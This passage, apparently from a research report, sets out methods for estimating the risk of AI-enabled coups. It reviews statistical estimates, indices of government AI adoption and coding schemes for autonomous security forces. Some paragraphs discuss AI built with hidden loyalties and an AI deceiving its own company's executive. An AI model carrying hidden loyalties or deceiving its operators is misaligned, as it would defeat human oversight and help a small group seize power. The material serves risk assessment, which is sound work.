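Turmoil is easier to fit into existing models. Forethought expects job losses, sharper rivalry between states and disputes over new issues, such as rights for AI systems, to raise the risk of both coups and gradual power grabs. Instability is already a standard predictor, so a model would capture some of this effect even without a measure of AI.

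The report also compares taxes on AI companies with oil revenue. Governments funded by oil depend less on taxing their citizens, so they may feel less need to answer to them. Cebotari and colleagues cite the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, who found that dependence on commodity exports raised the risk of civil war but not the risk of coups. The oil comparison is therefore a weak reason to add AI revenue to a coup model. It may apply better to gradual power grabs, since the argument is about leaders becoming less accountable.

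### What zero cases can show

Suppose that ten countries have each used the relevant kinds of AI for four years. That makes 40 country-years without an AI-enabled coup. If the annual risk is *p* and the country-years are independent, the chance of seeing no event is (1 − *p*)^40. The highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^40 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2 percent.

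With *n* cases and no events, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. Here the limit is 3/40, or 7.5 percent.

A 7.5 percent annual risk would be about twice the rate among flagged countries in the earlier threshold example, and over 30 years it would mean a 90 percent chance of at least one event. The 40 country-years without an event are also what one would expect if the risk were zero, so they are no cause for alarm, but they do little to rule out a high risk.

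The record is too short to distinguish between estimates that people hold. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025), also transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson guessed that the United States has about a 10 percent risk of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. He put the risk of a coup from existing political trends without AI at about 2 percent. Spread evenly, these are annual risks of 0.35 and 0.07 percent. The chance of 40 quiet country-years is 87 percent under the first and 97 percent under the second. Someone who thought the two equally likely would still give the higher one a 47 percent chance after seeing the record. It would take about 850 quiet country-years to push the upper limit on annual risk down to 0.35 percent.

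Three things make the limit weaker still:

- Countries that buy similar AI systems from the same companies aren't independent cases, so 40 country-years may contain the information of far fewer.
- The count depends on what qualifies as relevant AI. If only the systems described by Forethought qualify, there have been no relevant country-years, and the rule gives no limit at all.
- Nobody may notice or report that AI helped in a coup, so no recorded cases doesn't necessarily mean no cases.

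### Estimates from comparable events

One alternative is to start from the rate of a similar event, known as a reference class. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Davidson says that small groups have seized countries through military coups, the removal of checks on power and armed uprisings, and that AI could assist all three. Each suggests a different starting rate, and even within one route the choice matters a great deal:

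| Reference class | Annual rate | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to overstay in parliamentary democracies | 0.04% | 1.3% |
| Coup attempts in countries that a coup model doesn't flag | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| Attempts to overstay in presidential democracies | 1.6% | 38% |

The United States belongs in both the second and third rows. Davidson's 2 percent estimate without AI is lower than the figure in either row, perhaps because he had in mind successful seizures and a democracy richer and older than most. The 38 percent figure would be a bad estimate for the United States, since many of the presidential democracies in the data were poor and had weak institutions.

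An assessor can start with the rate from a reference class and adjust it as new evidence arrives. Suppose the starting rate is 0.3 percent a year, weighted as if it came from one event in 333 country-years. Forty more country-years without an event would lower it to one in 373, or 0.27 percent. Because the result depends mostly on the starting rate, the assessor should publish results for at least two reference classes.

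### Estimates built from steps

Another approach is to divide the path to an AI-enabled coup into steps and estimate each one:

risk = P(AI is capable enough) × P(few people control it) × P(somebody tries) × P(the attempt succeeds).

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying invented values of 50, 40, 30 and 50 percent gives a 3 percent risk over the whole period. Values of 70, 60, 50 and 70 percent give nearly 15 percent, and values of 30, 20, 15 and 30 percent give less than 0.3 percent. Moderate disagreement about each step can therefore produce a fiftyfold difference in the total risk.

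The method is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Davidson and his interviewer on AXRP, Daniel Filan, raise doubts about every step.

Whether AI will be capable enough is uncertain. In 2025 Davidson expected strategic planning to improve later than coding or mathematics, because training works best with quick feedback and political plans take a long time to show results. But he thinks some forms of power grab need much less capable AI. Existing systems could already help a government with surveillance and censorship, and limited military drones might be enough for a president the army is reluctant to oppose. The first step should therefore have a higher probability for gradual power grabs than for a coup carried out by robots.

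Control of AI may not become concentrated enough to enable a coup. With two or more leading companies, each company's AI could check the others' for hidden loyalties, and armed forces could buy from more than one. However, rising costs could leave only a few companies, or a government could merge their work into a single project. Forethought considers a single project much more dangerous but sees a serious risk even with several projects.

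People who could use AI to stage a coup may choose not to. A company that built hidden loyalties into its AI would have to worry that someone might find them years later with a better test. Filan added that an executive whose AI could deceive everyone else should fear that it was deceiving him too. Davidson was not persuaded, because a company might have good evidence that its AI was reliable, but he agreed that companies worried about unreliable AI would be slower to spread it through the armed forces.

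An attempt may also fail for technical reasons. Davidson expects armed forces to use hundreds of different AI systems, built in different ways and already guarded against foreign sabotage. It might be impossible for one small group to control them all. These doubts come from a proponent of the theory and a largely sympathetic interviewer, so a determined sceptic would probably set several of the probabilities lower.

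Multiplying the probabilities of steps also has a bias, because it covers only the paths that somebody thought to include. On AXRP, Davidson based his estimate for the United States partly on two imagined steps with a 40 percent chance each, which gives 16 percent, and he treated that as roughly 10. He then noticed that he had considered one route at a time and that perhaps the company and presidential routes should be added. If each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 19 percent if they were independent, and as low as 10 percent if they always occurred together. They aren't independent, because both depend on powerful AI arriving.

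### Expert estimates

Davidson's figures are the most specific public estimates, but they deserve little weight as numbers. On AXRP he called his 10 percent "very made up". In the Future of Life Institute interview he would not give a number for the next five years, although he thought the risk was real if AI soon automated AI research. Both interviews give one person's guess, and he has spent more time than most people thinking about reasons to worry.

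His estimate also can't be spread evenly over time, because he expects the danger to rise and then pass. AI systems built to uphold the law could eventually make coups harder than they are now. If the whole 10 percent fell within five years, the annual risk would be about 2.1 percent rather than 0.35 percent. That is about the current worldwide rate of ordinary coup attempts, but existing models predict almost none in this country.

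A structured exercise would be more reliable than a single guess. The assessor should recruit people who disagree, including specialists in coups, military procurement and AI as well as forecasters with good records. They should all receive the same definition of the event, the same countries and the same end date. Each should estimate the probability of every step alone and write down the reasons, then read the others' anonymized reasons and revise. Some questions should be settled within a year or two, so the assessor can see whose probabilities are well calibrated.

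How the assessor combines the answers can matter as much as who gives them. If three experts estimate 0.1, 2 and 10 percent, the average is 4 percent, the median is 2 percent, and averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 1.3 percent. The assessor should choose the method before seeing the answers and publish the full range, since a single figure would hide that one expert's estimate is a hundred times another's.

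### Conditional forecasts

Experts may find it easier to say how risky a country would be under stated conditions. If C is the condition,

risk = P(C) × P(coup if C) + P(not C) × P(coup if not C).

Suppose forecasters give a country a 20 percent chance of having, within ten years, autonomous units that can hold its capital without human soldiers. They put the risk of an AI-enabled coup over those ten years at 5 percent if the country has such units and 0.5 percent if it doesn't. The overall risk is then 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5%, or 1.4 percent.

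With this form, forecasts about C can be scored even if no coup ever happens. If the country builds such units, the assessor already has a new estimate of 5 percent. In the Cognitive Revolution transcript, Davidson suggests tracking several things that could serve as conditions, including how far the leading AI company is ahead of its rivals, how much of the government and armed forces AI has automated, and how much legislators and courts know about how officials and companies use the most dangerous systems.

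The 5 percent is still a judgement, and it doesn't show that autonomous units would cause the extra risk, because a leader who already wanted to escape the army's control might be the most eager to buy them. A conditional forecast can still help the assessor decide which changes to watch for, if the question defines each condition precisely enough for two people to agree on whether it has been met.

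## Measuring how far governments have adopted AI

Davidson suggests tracking, among other conditions, how much of a government's work AI has automated. An assessor would need a figure for nearly 200 countries. Several organisations publish related scores, but most measure how well placed a country is to use AI, which is weak evidence of how much its government uses AI or whether the government could manage without it.

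### Readiness, policy, use and dependence

The indices mix four things that an assessor should keep apart:

- Readiness is whether a government could use AI, given its internet connections, skills and money.
- Policy is what it has announced or enacted, such as a national AI strategy.
- Use is the work that AI does in government offices now.
- Dependence is what would stop if somebody switched the AI off, and what would change if somebody redirected it.

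A country can score high on one measure and low on another. Pakistan rose from 136th to 119th in the United Nations' 2026 ranking of digital government, after passing a law on digital transformation in 2025. According to the UN survey, as quoted in Arab News' *Pakistan jumps 17 places in UN digital public service delivery rankings*, adopting a law doesn't show that it has had its effects.

Dependence matters most for coups, because officials can refuse an illegal order only while the government still needs them. For the case where the AI is switched off, a simple measure is

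dependence = 1 − (work staff could do without the AI / normal workload).

If a benefits office handles 10,000 claims a month and its staff could handle 2,000 without AI, its dependence on AI is 80 percent. Redirection of the AI needs a separate check, because the office would still process all 10,000 claims, but under somebody else's rules.

### What the main indices contain

The UN's E-Government Development Index has the longest record. It averages three equally weighted scores, for online public services, telecommunications, and the population's education and skills, according to Infobae's *Cuáles son los 10 países que tienen el mayor nivel de desarrollo* (2026). None of the three measures AI. The online services score comes closest to measuring use, but it covers what citizens can do on a website, not how officials reach decisions. According to Biometric Update's *Kazakhstan enters UN’s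 top digital government tier as AI raises the stakes*, 77.5 percent of the 72 services assessed in 2026 were at least partly digital and 27.4 percent were fully online.

The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* averages about 30 indicators in four groups: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. They include fixed telephone lines, tariffs and the reliability of the post. Only one, on scientific papers and patents, covers AI research directly, and none covers government use of AI. The IMF rescales each indicator to run from 0 to 1:

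(*x* − lowest country's value) / (highest country's value − lowest country's value).

A country's score can therefore fall because the leading country improved. The IMF also warns that many indicators are based on people's perceptions and advises against using the index to rank countries.

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. In the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored 195 countries on 69 indicators grouped into six pillars. One pillar, Policy Capacity, measures policy fairly directly, and 18 countries score zero on it, including Niger, Chad and Sudan. Another, Public Sector Adoption, combines policies that encourage officials to try AI with a government's ability to deliver services online, so a country can score well on it without using much AI.

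Some of the adoption scores are hard to believe as measures of AI use. Uganda (70.8) scores higher than the United Kingdom (68.9), and China (49.0) scores about the same as Burkina Faso (48.4). Iida and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders have little access to data on Chinese deployments, and they think China's overall rank of eighth is too low. The index would be least reliable for governments that automate their work in secret, which may be the ones an assessor most needs to measure.

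Stanford University's tool, described in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), covers national AI research, talent, investment and similar factors in 36 countries. It measures the strength of a country's AI sector, of which government is only a small part. The Digital Government Index from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, is more relevant. Its results for 36 members and 8 candidate countries appear in a 2026 report, which MDIA's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* summarises. The results mainly cover policies and management, such as whether a senior official is responsible for government data.

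According to *OECD*, isoclivecivic's summary of the OECD report, governments increasingly rely on outside suppliers for technical expertise and risk losing their own. Only six member countries have a dedicated strategy for digital skills in the civil service. This evidence doesn't give each country a score, but it suggests that dependence on suppliers is worth measuring.

| Index | Latest edition | Countries | Mainly measures |
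|---|---|---|---|
| UN E-Government Development Index | 2026 | 194 | Readiness, with some use of digital services |
| Oxford Insights | 2025, corrected in January 2026 | 195 | Readiness and policy |
| IMF | 2023 only | 174 | Readiness |
| Stanford | 2025, with data to 2024 | 36 in the 2024 release | Strength of the national AI sector |
| OECD Digital Government Index | 2025 | 44 | Policy, with some use |

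### Missing data and changes of method

The IMF's scores cover only one year. In December 2024 the IMF withdrew the overall scores of nine economies, including Afghanistan, Somalia and South Sudan, because each had data for less than a quarter of the indicators in one of the four groups. A country with data for only 30 percent of the indicators in every group would still get a score.

Oxford Insights has changed both the method and the focus of its *Government AI Readiness Index*. The first edition, in 2017, covered only OECD members, and the second covered 194 countries and territories (Oxford Insights, 2019). The 2024 edition had 40 indicators in three pillars (Tashkent Times, 2025). In 2025 the number of indicators rose to 69, and the focus changed from how ready a government is to use AI in public services to how far it can harness AI to benefit the public. China climbed from 23rd to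 8th between those two editions, but the ranks alone don't show how much of the rise was real.

Oxford Insights also published incorrect scores in December 2025 and replaced them the next month. The first version ranked China 6th and the Philippines 49th (Cruz, 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*). The corrected version ranks them 8th and 43rd. As with coup lists, an assessor should save a dated copy of the file.

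Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool once compared up to 29 countries on 23 indicators (ADR Association, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*). The 2024 version had 42 indicators, and *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes a further revision with fewer. Users can set their own weights, so anyone citing a Stanford rank should state the weights used.

### The indices as predictors of coups

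Most of the indices cover too few years to test. The IMF index has only one year of data, so it can't show change. Stanford's yearly rankings begin in 2017 and leave out more than 150 countries. Oxford's index has covered nearly every country since 2019, but the editions before 2025 measured something different.

Only the UN index covers a period with many coup attempts. The United Nations lists 13 editions from 2001 to 2024, and the 2026 survey is the 14th. Roughly 80 of the 500 or so attempts on Powell and Thyne's list have happened since 2001. That is probably enough attempts to detect a predictor that doubles the risk, but the index measures digital government, not AI.

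The indices correlate with income, though less than one might expect. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati 2025) regresses seven indices on the logarithm of income per person and whether a country is in Latin America or the Caribbean. Together, these two variables accounted for 39 percent of the variation in Oxford's 2023 scores and 43 percent in the IMF's, but only 3 percent in Stanford's, probably because Stanford covers few countries and most of them are rich or large. A doubling of income was associated with about five more points out of 100 on Oxford's index.

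If the other predictors explained 43 percent of the variation in the index, the standard error of its coefficient would be multiplied by 1/√(1 − 0.43), or about 1.3, which is manageable. But a coup model also includes democracy and a young population, and the IMF index contains measures of schooling, government effectiveness and "voice and accountability", which is partly a measure of democracy. Much of the variation in the index that income doesn't explain may therefore reflect other familiar predictors.

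Using both the Oxford and IMF indices doesn't help much. Their scores have a correlation of 0.93, so including both would inflate the standard errors of their coefficients by a factor of about 2.7. Their agreement also doesn't confirm that either is right, because both use UN data. UCLA's *Data Critique* lists the UN telecommunications index among the sources for Oxford's 2024 edition, and the IMF index uses UN data on internet access, education and online services.

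The scores vary among countries with a serious coup risk. Public Sector Adoption scores range from 2 in Guinea-Bissau to 63 in Benin, with a median of 16, across ten countries that have had coup attempts since 2020: Benin, Burkina Faso, Gabon, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Madagascar, Mali, Myanmar, Niger and Sudan. Mali scores 27 and Malawi 6, although the two countries differ little in income. It is unclear whether the gap has anything to do with AI.

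### Why the coefficient would be hard to read

If higher AI adoption scores went with fewer coups, AI might be deterring plotters, but wealth, competent administration or early arrests would produce the same pattern.

A positive coefficient would also be hard to interpret, because AI might make it easier to seize power, or frightened rulers might buy more of it. Some governments also invest in AI to raise their scores, which Levy Yeyati calls investing "for the index". Saudi Arabia, for example, officially aims to rank among the top 15 countries in AI. If insecure rulers were especially keen on the prestige of a high ranking, the index would be associated with coups even if governments weren't using any AI.

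A coup can also lower the score afterwards, since donors may suspend aid, skilled staff may leave and ministries may stop publishing data.

Whether high scores are linked with more or less coup risk may even depend on which events a model counts. South Korea came first in the UN's 2026 index and, according to the Global Government Forum headline *Korea, Australia and Portugal ranked top for digital government*, near the top of the OECD's. President Yoon's attempt in 2024 would help to link high scores with more risk in a model of self-coups, but a model of attempts to remove leaders would not include it.

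### Running the test anyway

The test is cheap, and it shows whether digital government adds anything before better AI data exist.

1. Use the UN's online services score from each edition as first published. Carry it forward until the next edition came out, because nobody had the 2026 score before 19 November 2026.
2. Convert the scores to percentile ranks within each edition, to remove the worldwide upward trend. The global average for the whole index rose from 0.6382 to 0.6675 in two years, according to Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh up three notches in UN e-govt index*.
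3. Fit a model with coup history, income and the rank, then apply the removal test to the rank.
4. Repeat the test for self-coups, with their own baseline.
5. Run a placebo test by using the 2026 ranks to "predict" coups from the 1970s. If they do this about as well as earlier ranks predict recent coups, the index is only marking out countries that have long been stable or unstable.
6. Publish the range of estimates as well as the best one, including a result of no improvement.

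The sensible course is to record the current scores in Oxford's index and test them against coup attempts over the next ten years. Until then, any weight an assessor gives them is a matter of judgement.

### Sources closer to use and dependence

Some governments publish inventories of their AI systems. The United States has required most federal agencies to do so since an executive order in December 2020. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported about 1,200 current and planned uses at 20 agencies, most of them not yet in operation. Only five agencies had given complete information on every use, and two had listed systems that turned out not to be AI. The 2024 inventory, as first published that December, listed more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies, and officials judged that 227 of these uses could affect people's rights or safety.

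A count like this is hard to interpret. A chatbot used by 50,000 officials and a tool used by five scientists each count as one entry, and a rise may only reflect better reporting. The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, where the danger of a coup would be greatest. It also leaves out state governments, which run much of the benefits system. Mello and Nagireddy (2026) reported that 44 state programmes for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, must recheck the eligibility of millions of people under new rules by January 2027. Six agencies had decided to use AI tools for this and 21 states were considering them. The share using AI by the deadline could therefore be anywhere from 14 to about 60 percent, and no national index would show the difference.

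Procurement records show who supplies a system, for how long and at what price. A long contract with a single supplier suggests dependence, especially if the supplier keeps the data or the software. Spending alone can be a misleading measure of use. In August 2025 OpenAI offered its chatbot to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, so a measure based on spending would have recorded almost no use. Procurement records also leave out secret purchases and AI features added to existing software.

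Surveys of civil servants can find AI use that nobody has registered. Apolitical (2026), a learning platform for governments, offered a self-assessment that 5,000 public servants in 26 countries completed in 2025. The sample wasn't random, because anyone could take the free test and people interested in AI were more likely to. Even a random sample of that size, about 190 people per country, would give national percentages a margin of error of about seven points. ITIF's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) also examines how public servants use AI in practice. A survey for a coup assessment should ask whether the respondent's office could do its job next week without AI, a question that is rarely asked.

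AI companies know who uses their products, but publish little about use by governments. In Anthropic's September 2025 figures, countries with 1 percent higher income per person used its Claude models about 0.7 percent more per person. The figures don't separate officials from other users, and they exclude countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, including China and Russia.

### A coding sheet for one government function

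None of these sources shows who controls an AI system or whether staff could manage without it. An assessor can find this out for one government function at a time, such as tax, benefits or policing, by scoring its main AI system from 0 to 2 on each of five questions. Security forces need a separate scoring sheet because the issue there is who can use force.

The Dutch tax authority's model for childcare benefits is a well-documented case for testing such a measure. From 2013, the model gave applications a risk score, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that officials saw high scores without the reasons for them. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly because of harsh repayment rules, and the Dutch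 government resigned over this in January 2021.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 | Dutch model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the AI decide? | Nothing, it only informs | Which cases staff examine | The outcome, without approval | 1 |
| Who can change its instructions? | The agency, with outside approval | The agency alone | One official or supplier | 1, tentatively |
| Who reviews it? | An outside body, routinely | An outside body, after complaints | Nobody outside the agency | 1 |
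| Could staff refuse its output? | Yes, and they can see the reasons | Formally, but without the reasons | No | 1 |
| Could staff take over? | Within days | Within months | No, the skills or staff have gone | 0 |

The second code is tentative because the authority ran the model itself, but a model that learns from new cases can also change without anyone instructing it to. The last code is 0 because the model only chose which files to check, so the authority could retire it and go on paying benefits. A system can therefore do great harm even when the government hardly depends on it, and an assessor who looked only at scandals would misjudge dependence.

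If the authority had instead let the model stop payments by itself and dismissed the officials who checked its choices, the first and fourth codes would rise from 1 to 2, and the last from 0 to 2. Oxford's adoption score might not change, but a minister who controlled the model could then cut off payments to a particular group without asking any official to do it.

Two people should fill in each sheet separately and then compare. Simple agreement flatters them, because they will sometimes agree by luck, so the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

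kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two coders agree on 80 percent of codes and would agree on 40 percent by chance, kappa is 0.67. That is tolerable for a first attempt, but the questions with the most disagreement need clearer wording.

Two coders would fill in 150 sheets to code three functions in the 25 countries with the highest ordinary coup risk. The assessor should add some rich democracies. Where no evidence exists, the code should be "unknown", not 0, because otherwise the governments that disclose the least would look the least dependent on AI.

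## Measuring reliance on autonomous and AI-run security forces

An AI-run ministry can cut off people's benefits, but holding a parliament building takes armed people or machines. For armies and police, an assessor should measure how many people must cooperate before anyone can use armed force inside the country. The assessor should also count the independent commands that could refuse to join in or step in to stop it.

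Some coups are started by very few people. Forethought cites coups carried out by 150 soldiers in Gabon in the 1960s, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and 10 in Ghana in 1981. The ten soldiers in Ghana could take over only because thousands of others didn't fight them. Machines would matter mainly by reducing the number of people in a position to resist, rather than the number needed to start a coup, so a count of the people a coup depends on should include everyone needed to keep control after the first night.

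### Why counting drones doesn't work

Each remotely flown drone needs a pilot, so flying 1,000 at once takes 1,000 pilots, plus people to launch and repair the drones. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a 2016 US Navy exercise in which one person supervised 13 prototype boats that worked together to identify, surround and harass a mock enemy vessel. At that ratio, 10 people could supervise 130 boats. A country with 1,000 piloted drones would have more machines than a country with those 130 boats, but it would depend on at least 100 times as many people.

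A count also doesn't show who gives the orders. Five hundred drones divided among five rival forces are probably less useful to a plotter than 100 commanded by the head of the presidential guard.

### Rival security forces as a template

Counterbalancing is coup-proofing that relies on rival forces, such as presidential guards and militarised police. The most useful data on it come from *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin 2021), which introduces a dataset of 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. The dataset records who commands each force and how the government staffs, equips and deploys it, and it counts the potential counterweights in each country.

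Collecting such data is slow. De Bruin wrote in a project description that the first 65 countries took more than 1,200 sources. That is about 18 per country, so an assessor who codes 25 countries should expect to read several hundred documents.

De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) combines data on rival security forces with 16 case studies. It finds that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against leaders who had such forces, mainly because the forces gave some soldiers a reason to resist, and less because they made coordination harder. Leaders with rival forces didn't face fewer attempts, however. In *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, a Hamilton College interview about her later book, De Bruin says that creating rival forces can provoke new attempts. In a forecast that separates attempts from outcomes, the number of rival forces therefore belongs in the estimate of whether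 an attempt succeeds.

Confidence in the result depends partly on how researchers count rival forces. A reviewer of the book, writing on the website of PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, asks how the findings on coup success would change with other measures. The reviewer, who worked on the comparison of 66 coup predictors by Gassebner and colleagues, was already unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

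Given De Bruin's explanation, the count could be misleading when applied to machines, which have no reason of their own to resist a coup. For example, three rival forces might amount to one if their robots all take software updates from the same office.

To extend the coding, an assessor could add these columns for each force:

- how many armed systems can fire without approval, and how many need an operator
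- how many people must be on duty to use them
- who can change their instructions or switch them off
- which company supplies and updates the software
- whether the force may use them inside the country

Two forces would count as independent commands only if neither commander can dismiss the other and no single person can redirect the machines of both. For example, a country with an army, a presidential guard and a militarised police force has three forces, but it would have only two independent commands if the president's office runs the control software for the guard's and the police's robots, and those robots do most of the two forces' work. The columns would also show whether a country follows Forethought's proposals to buy military AI from several suppliers and to let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

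The United States shows why the plain count can move the wrong way. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone operations together (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (Ryan 2026), it will have its own staff, budget and purchasing powers, and the Pentagon wants Congress to help establish it by 1 October 2027. A July memo had already put one manager in charge of all unmanned systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). The new command would add one to the plain count, but if it also ended up controlling the software in every other command's drones, the number of independent commands would fall.

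Two other datasets can fill gaps. *States, the security sector, and the monopoly of violence* (2013) introduces data on informal and semi-official militias that support governments. These militias might buy cheap drones without the purchases appearing in any defence budget. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) introduces data on disloyalty among human forces, a check on rulers that might disappear if machines replace those forces.

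### What the existing data cover

Military spending per soldier is an unreliable measure of automation because it rises when a country raises pay as well as when it buys machines. If a country spends $10 billion on an army of 100,000, an extra $2 billion lifts spending from $100,000 to $120,000 per soldier whether it goes on robots or wages.

SIPRI (2026) estimates that the world spent $2.9 trillion on armed forces in 2025. The United States spent $954 billion, 7.5 percent less than in 2024. SIPRI links the slowdown in world spending largely to cuts in US military aid to other countries, so a fall in US spending per soldier that year would be weak evidence of a change in how US forces fight. SIPRI's figures for China and Russia are estimates. The assessor must get troop numbers from another source and check whether they include reservists and paramilitary police.

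Records of arms transfers are also a poor measure of drone ownership. SIPRI identified 162 states that received major arms in 2021–25, but that total covers all major weapons. The records also leave out what a country builds for itself. China's arms imports fell by 72 percent between 2016–20 and 2021–25 as it expanded its own production. Armed drones are spreading fast, so a yes-or-no column for ownership will distinguish fewer countries each year.

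SIPRI's dataset on autonomy is closer to what an assessor needs. In April 2017 it listed 381 military systems with some autonomous function, 175 of them armed, from 12 large arms-producing countries. The entries are models, so they don't show how many each country has or who commands them. The dataset also leaves out guided munitions, and it dates from when developers used machine learning to recognise targets only in experiments.

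For policing, the broadest source is Feldstein (2022), in *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*. Steven Feldstein found evidence that at least 97 of 179 governments used AI or big-data tools for public surveillance:

| Tool | Countries |
|---|---|
| Public facial recognition | 78 |
| Smart policing | 69 |
| Smart-city or safe-city platforms | 64 |
| Social media surveillance | 38 |

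The index doesn't separate legitimate from illegitimate uses, and Feldstein last updated it in March 2022. It also covers surveillance rather than force, and a government that uses cameras to find protesters still needs people to arrest them.

Feldstein leaves out automated border control, so an assessor has to look for it in procurement notices, which can show the supplier, the number of units and who maintains them. Published spending totals are too coarse. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025) puts public spending on AI-related contracts in 2023 at $831 million in the United States and $263 million in the United Kingdom, the two highest of 15 countries, but gives no separate figure for police or border systems. The assessor should read individual notices from the interior ministry, police and border agency, and search for armed or patrolling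 robots as well as for "AI", because vendors use that term loosely.

### What weapons do without approval

News reports often call any military drone autonomous. An assessor should sort systems by who makes each decision:

| Type | Who picks the target | Who decides to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A person | A person |
| Assisted targeting | Software suggests one | A person |
| Supervised autonomy | Software | Software, but a person can stop it |
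| Full autonomy | Software | Software, with no person involved |

The US definition, which FAS quotes from the 2012 version of the Pentagon's policy, covers both kinds of autonomy. It applies to any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

Of the 381 systems in SIPRI's 2017 dataset, 154 used autonomy somewhere in targeting. In 50 of these, software advised a person who decided whether to fire, and 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement. SIPRI couldn't tell whether another 31 could do so, and the remaining 24 were almost all unarmed. The share able to fire on their own was therefore between 32 percent (49 of 154) and 52 percent (80 of 154). Most of the 49 protected ships, vehicles or bases from incoming projectiles, and crews used the automatic mode only when a person would have been too slow.

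Militaries have since made more use of autonomy in war. SIPRI's 2026 yearbook describes AI-assisted targeting, autonomous weapons and drone swarms as routine in armed conflict, but it doesn't estimate how many weapons fire without human approval. It also mentions a push towards fully autonomous lethal drones, which suggests that these aren't yet standard. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, so a report that an army has used one could belong in any of several rows of the table.

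The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, an official told reporters that it didn't prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. Some autonomous weapons need a senior review, but a Pentagon statement in Breaking Defense's coverage suggested that no system had ever had to go through it, either because none had met the criteria or because each had received a waiver. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need.

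These rules may loosen, so an assessor should score the version in force on a stated date. On 5 June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or restricted commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

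### War abroad and policing at home

Most of the weapons in SIPRI's dataset would be of little use against a crowd. Their software recognised tanks by shape and height, or missiles by speed. Robotic sentry guns were the only type designed to detect people, and they couldn't distinguish civilians from soldiers. Robots also move more easily in the air or at sea than in a city, where they meet obstacles and unpredictable people. The closest thing to domestic use in 2017 was patrolling a known perimeter, such as a military base or a warehouse.

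Weapons built for war could still help plotters begin a coup. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with more than 100 drones that it had smuggled into Russia over several months, and SIPRI notes that armed forces have also used drones launched from inside enemy territory to assassinate senior officers. But a shortage of willing people has usually mattered more for controlling a capital for weeks than for killing a president's defenders.

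Some systems for external defence now operate at home. A recent Pentagon memorandum, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, speeds up approval of anti-drone systems in US airspace. Officials must record their reasons for refusing a request, and if they don't act on one within 30 days, the requester notifies the defence secretary's office. The memorandum doesn't change the rules on when forces may use the systems. An assessor should record such a system as present in the country but aimed at drones, and update the record if the military allows its use against people.

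### Three indicators

Each indicator runs from 0 to 2, and a higher score means that a small group would meet fewer obstacles.

| Indicator | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff needed per unit of domestic force, relative to a force without machines | More than 75% | 25–75% | Less than 25% |
| Separate authorisations for domestic use | Three or more | Two | One |
| Legal or technical limits on domestic use | A law, and a technical lock that the leader can't remove | One of the two | Neither, or the leader can lift them at will |

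For the staffing indicator, the unit of force could be guarding one government building against a crowd for 24 hours. Then

staff ratio = people needed with the machines / people needed without them.

Suppose the job takes 40 soldiers in each of three shifts, or 120 people. The government then buys 20 armed robots, which need six technicians a day, and keeps 10 soldiers per shift. If every robot needs its own operator, that adds 60 people, for a total of 96, a ratio of 0.8 and a score of 0. If one person can supervise five robots, the job takes 12 supervisors and 48 people in total, for a ratio of 0.4 and a score of 1. If the robots also no longer need soldiers beside them, 18 people are enough, the ratio is 0.15 and the score is 2. All three cases use 20 robots. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, so the assessor should publish the ratio as well as the score.

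An authorisation counts as separate only if the leader can't dismiss or overrule the person or body that gives it. A defence minister whom the president can dismiss doesn't count, but a parliament whose vote is required does. The assessor should list the number of independent commands beside this score, because another force may be able to stop a deployment even if it had no right to veto it.

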